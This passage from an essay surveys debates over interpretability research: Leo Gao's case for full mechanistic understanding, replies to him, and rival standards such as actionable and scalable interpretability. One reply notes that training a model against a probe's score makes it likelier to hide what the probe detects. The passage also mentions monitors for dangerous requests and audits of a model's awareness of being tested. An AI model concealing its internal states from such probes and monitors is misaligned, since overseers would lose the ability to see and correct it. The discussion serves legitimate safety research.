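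Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that vision in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger. He also argues that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works. As evidence of progress, he cites small models that his team trained to have sparse connections. The team could explain some of their behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, while a 2022 explanation of a similarly simple behaviour in an ordinary model needed more than two dozen attention heads. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team built its models to be easy to understand.

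One reply to Gao was that a model contains too much detail for any person to grasp, and that self-repair makes even partial explanations unreliable. Another supported him on the grounds that pragmatic tools have a built-in limit, because training a model against a signal such as a probe's score makes the model more likely to hide what the probe detects.

Others have proposed different standards. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests training specialised AI assistants to interpret other models, which would tie explanations to measurable behaviour without requiring people to understand every part. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique from 2026, objects that such standards reward whatever beats simpler methods and neglect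 understanding. It argues that natural language autoencoders fail on both counts, because they can invent the thoughts they are supposed to reveal and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence.

That judgement seems too harsh, given that Anthropic used the descriptions to find faulty training data. But the objection applies when someone treats a description as an explanation. The two camps often need different claims from the table at the start of this section. A monitor for dangerous requests needs only decodable information, as long as the probe still works on new data. An audit that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested requires that steering works. Gao's debugger needs the fourth claim, and so does anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave in untested situations.
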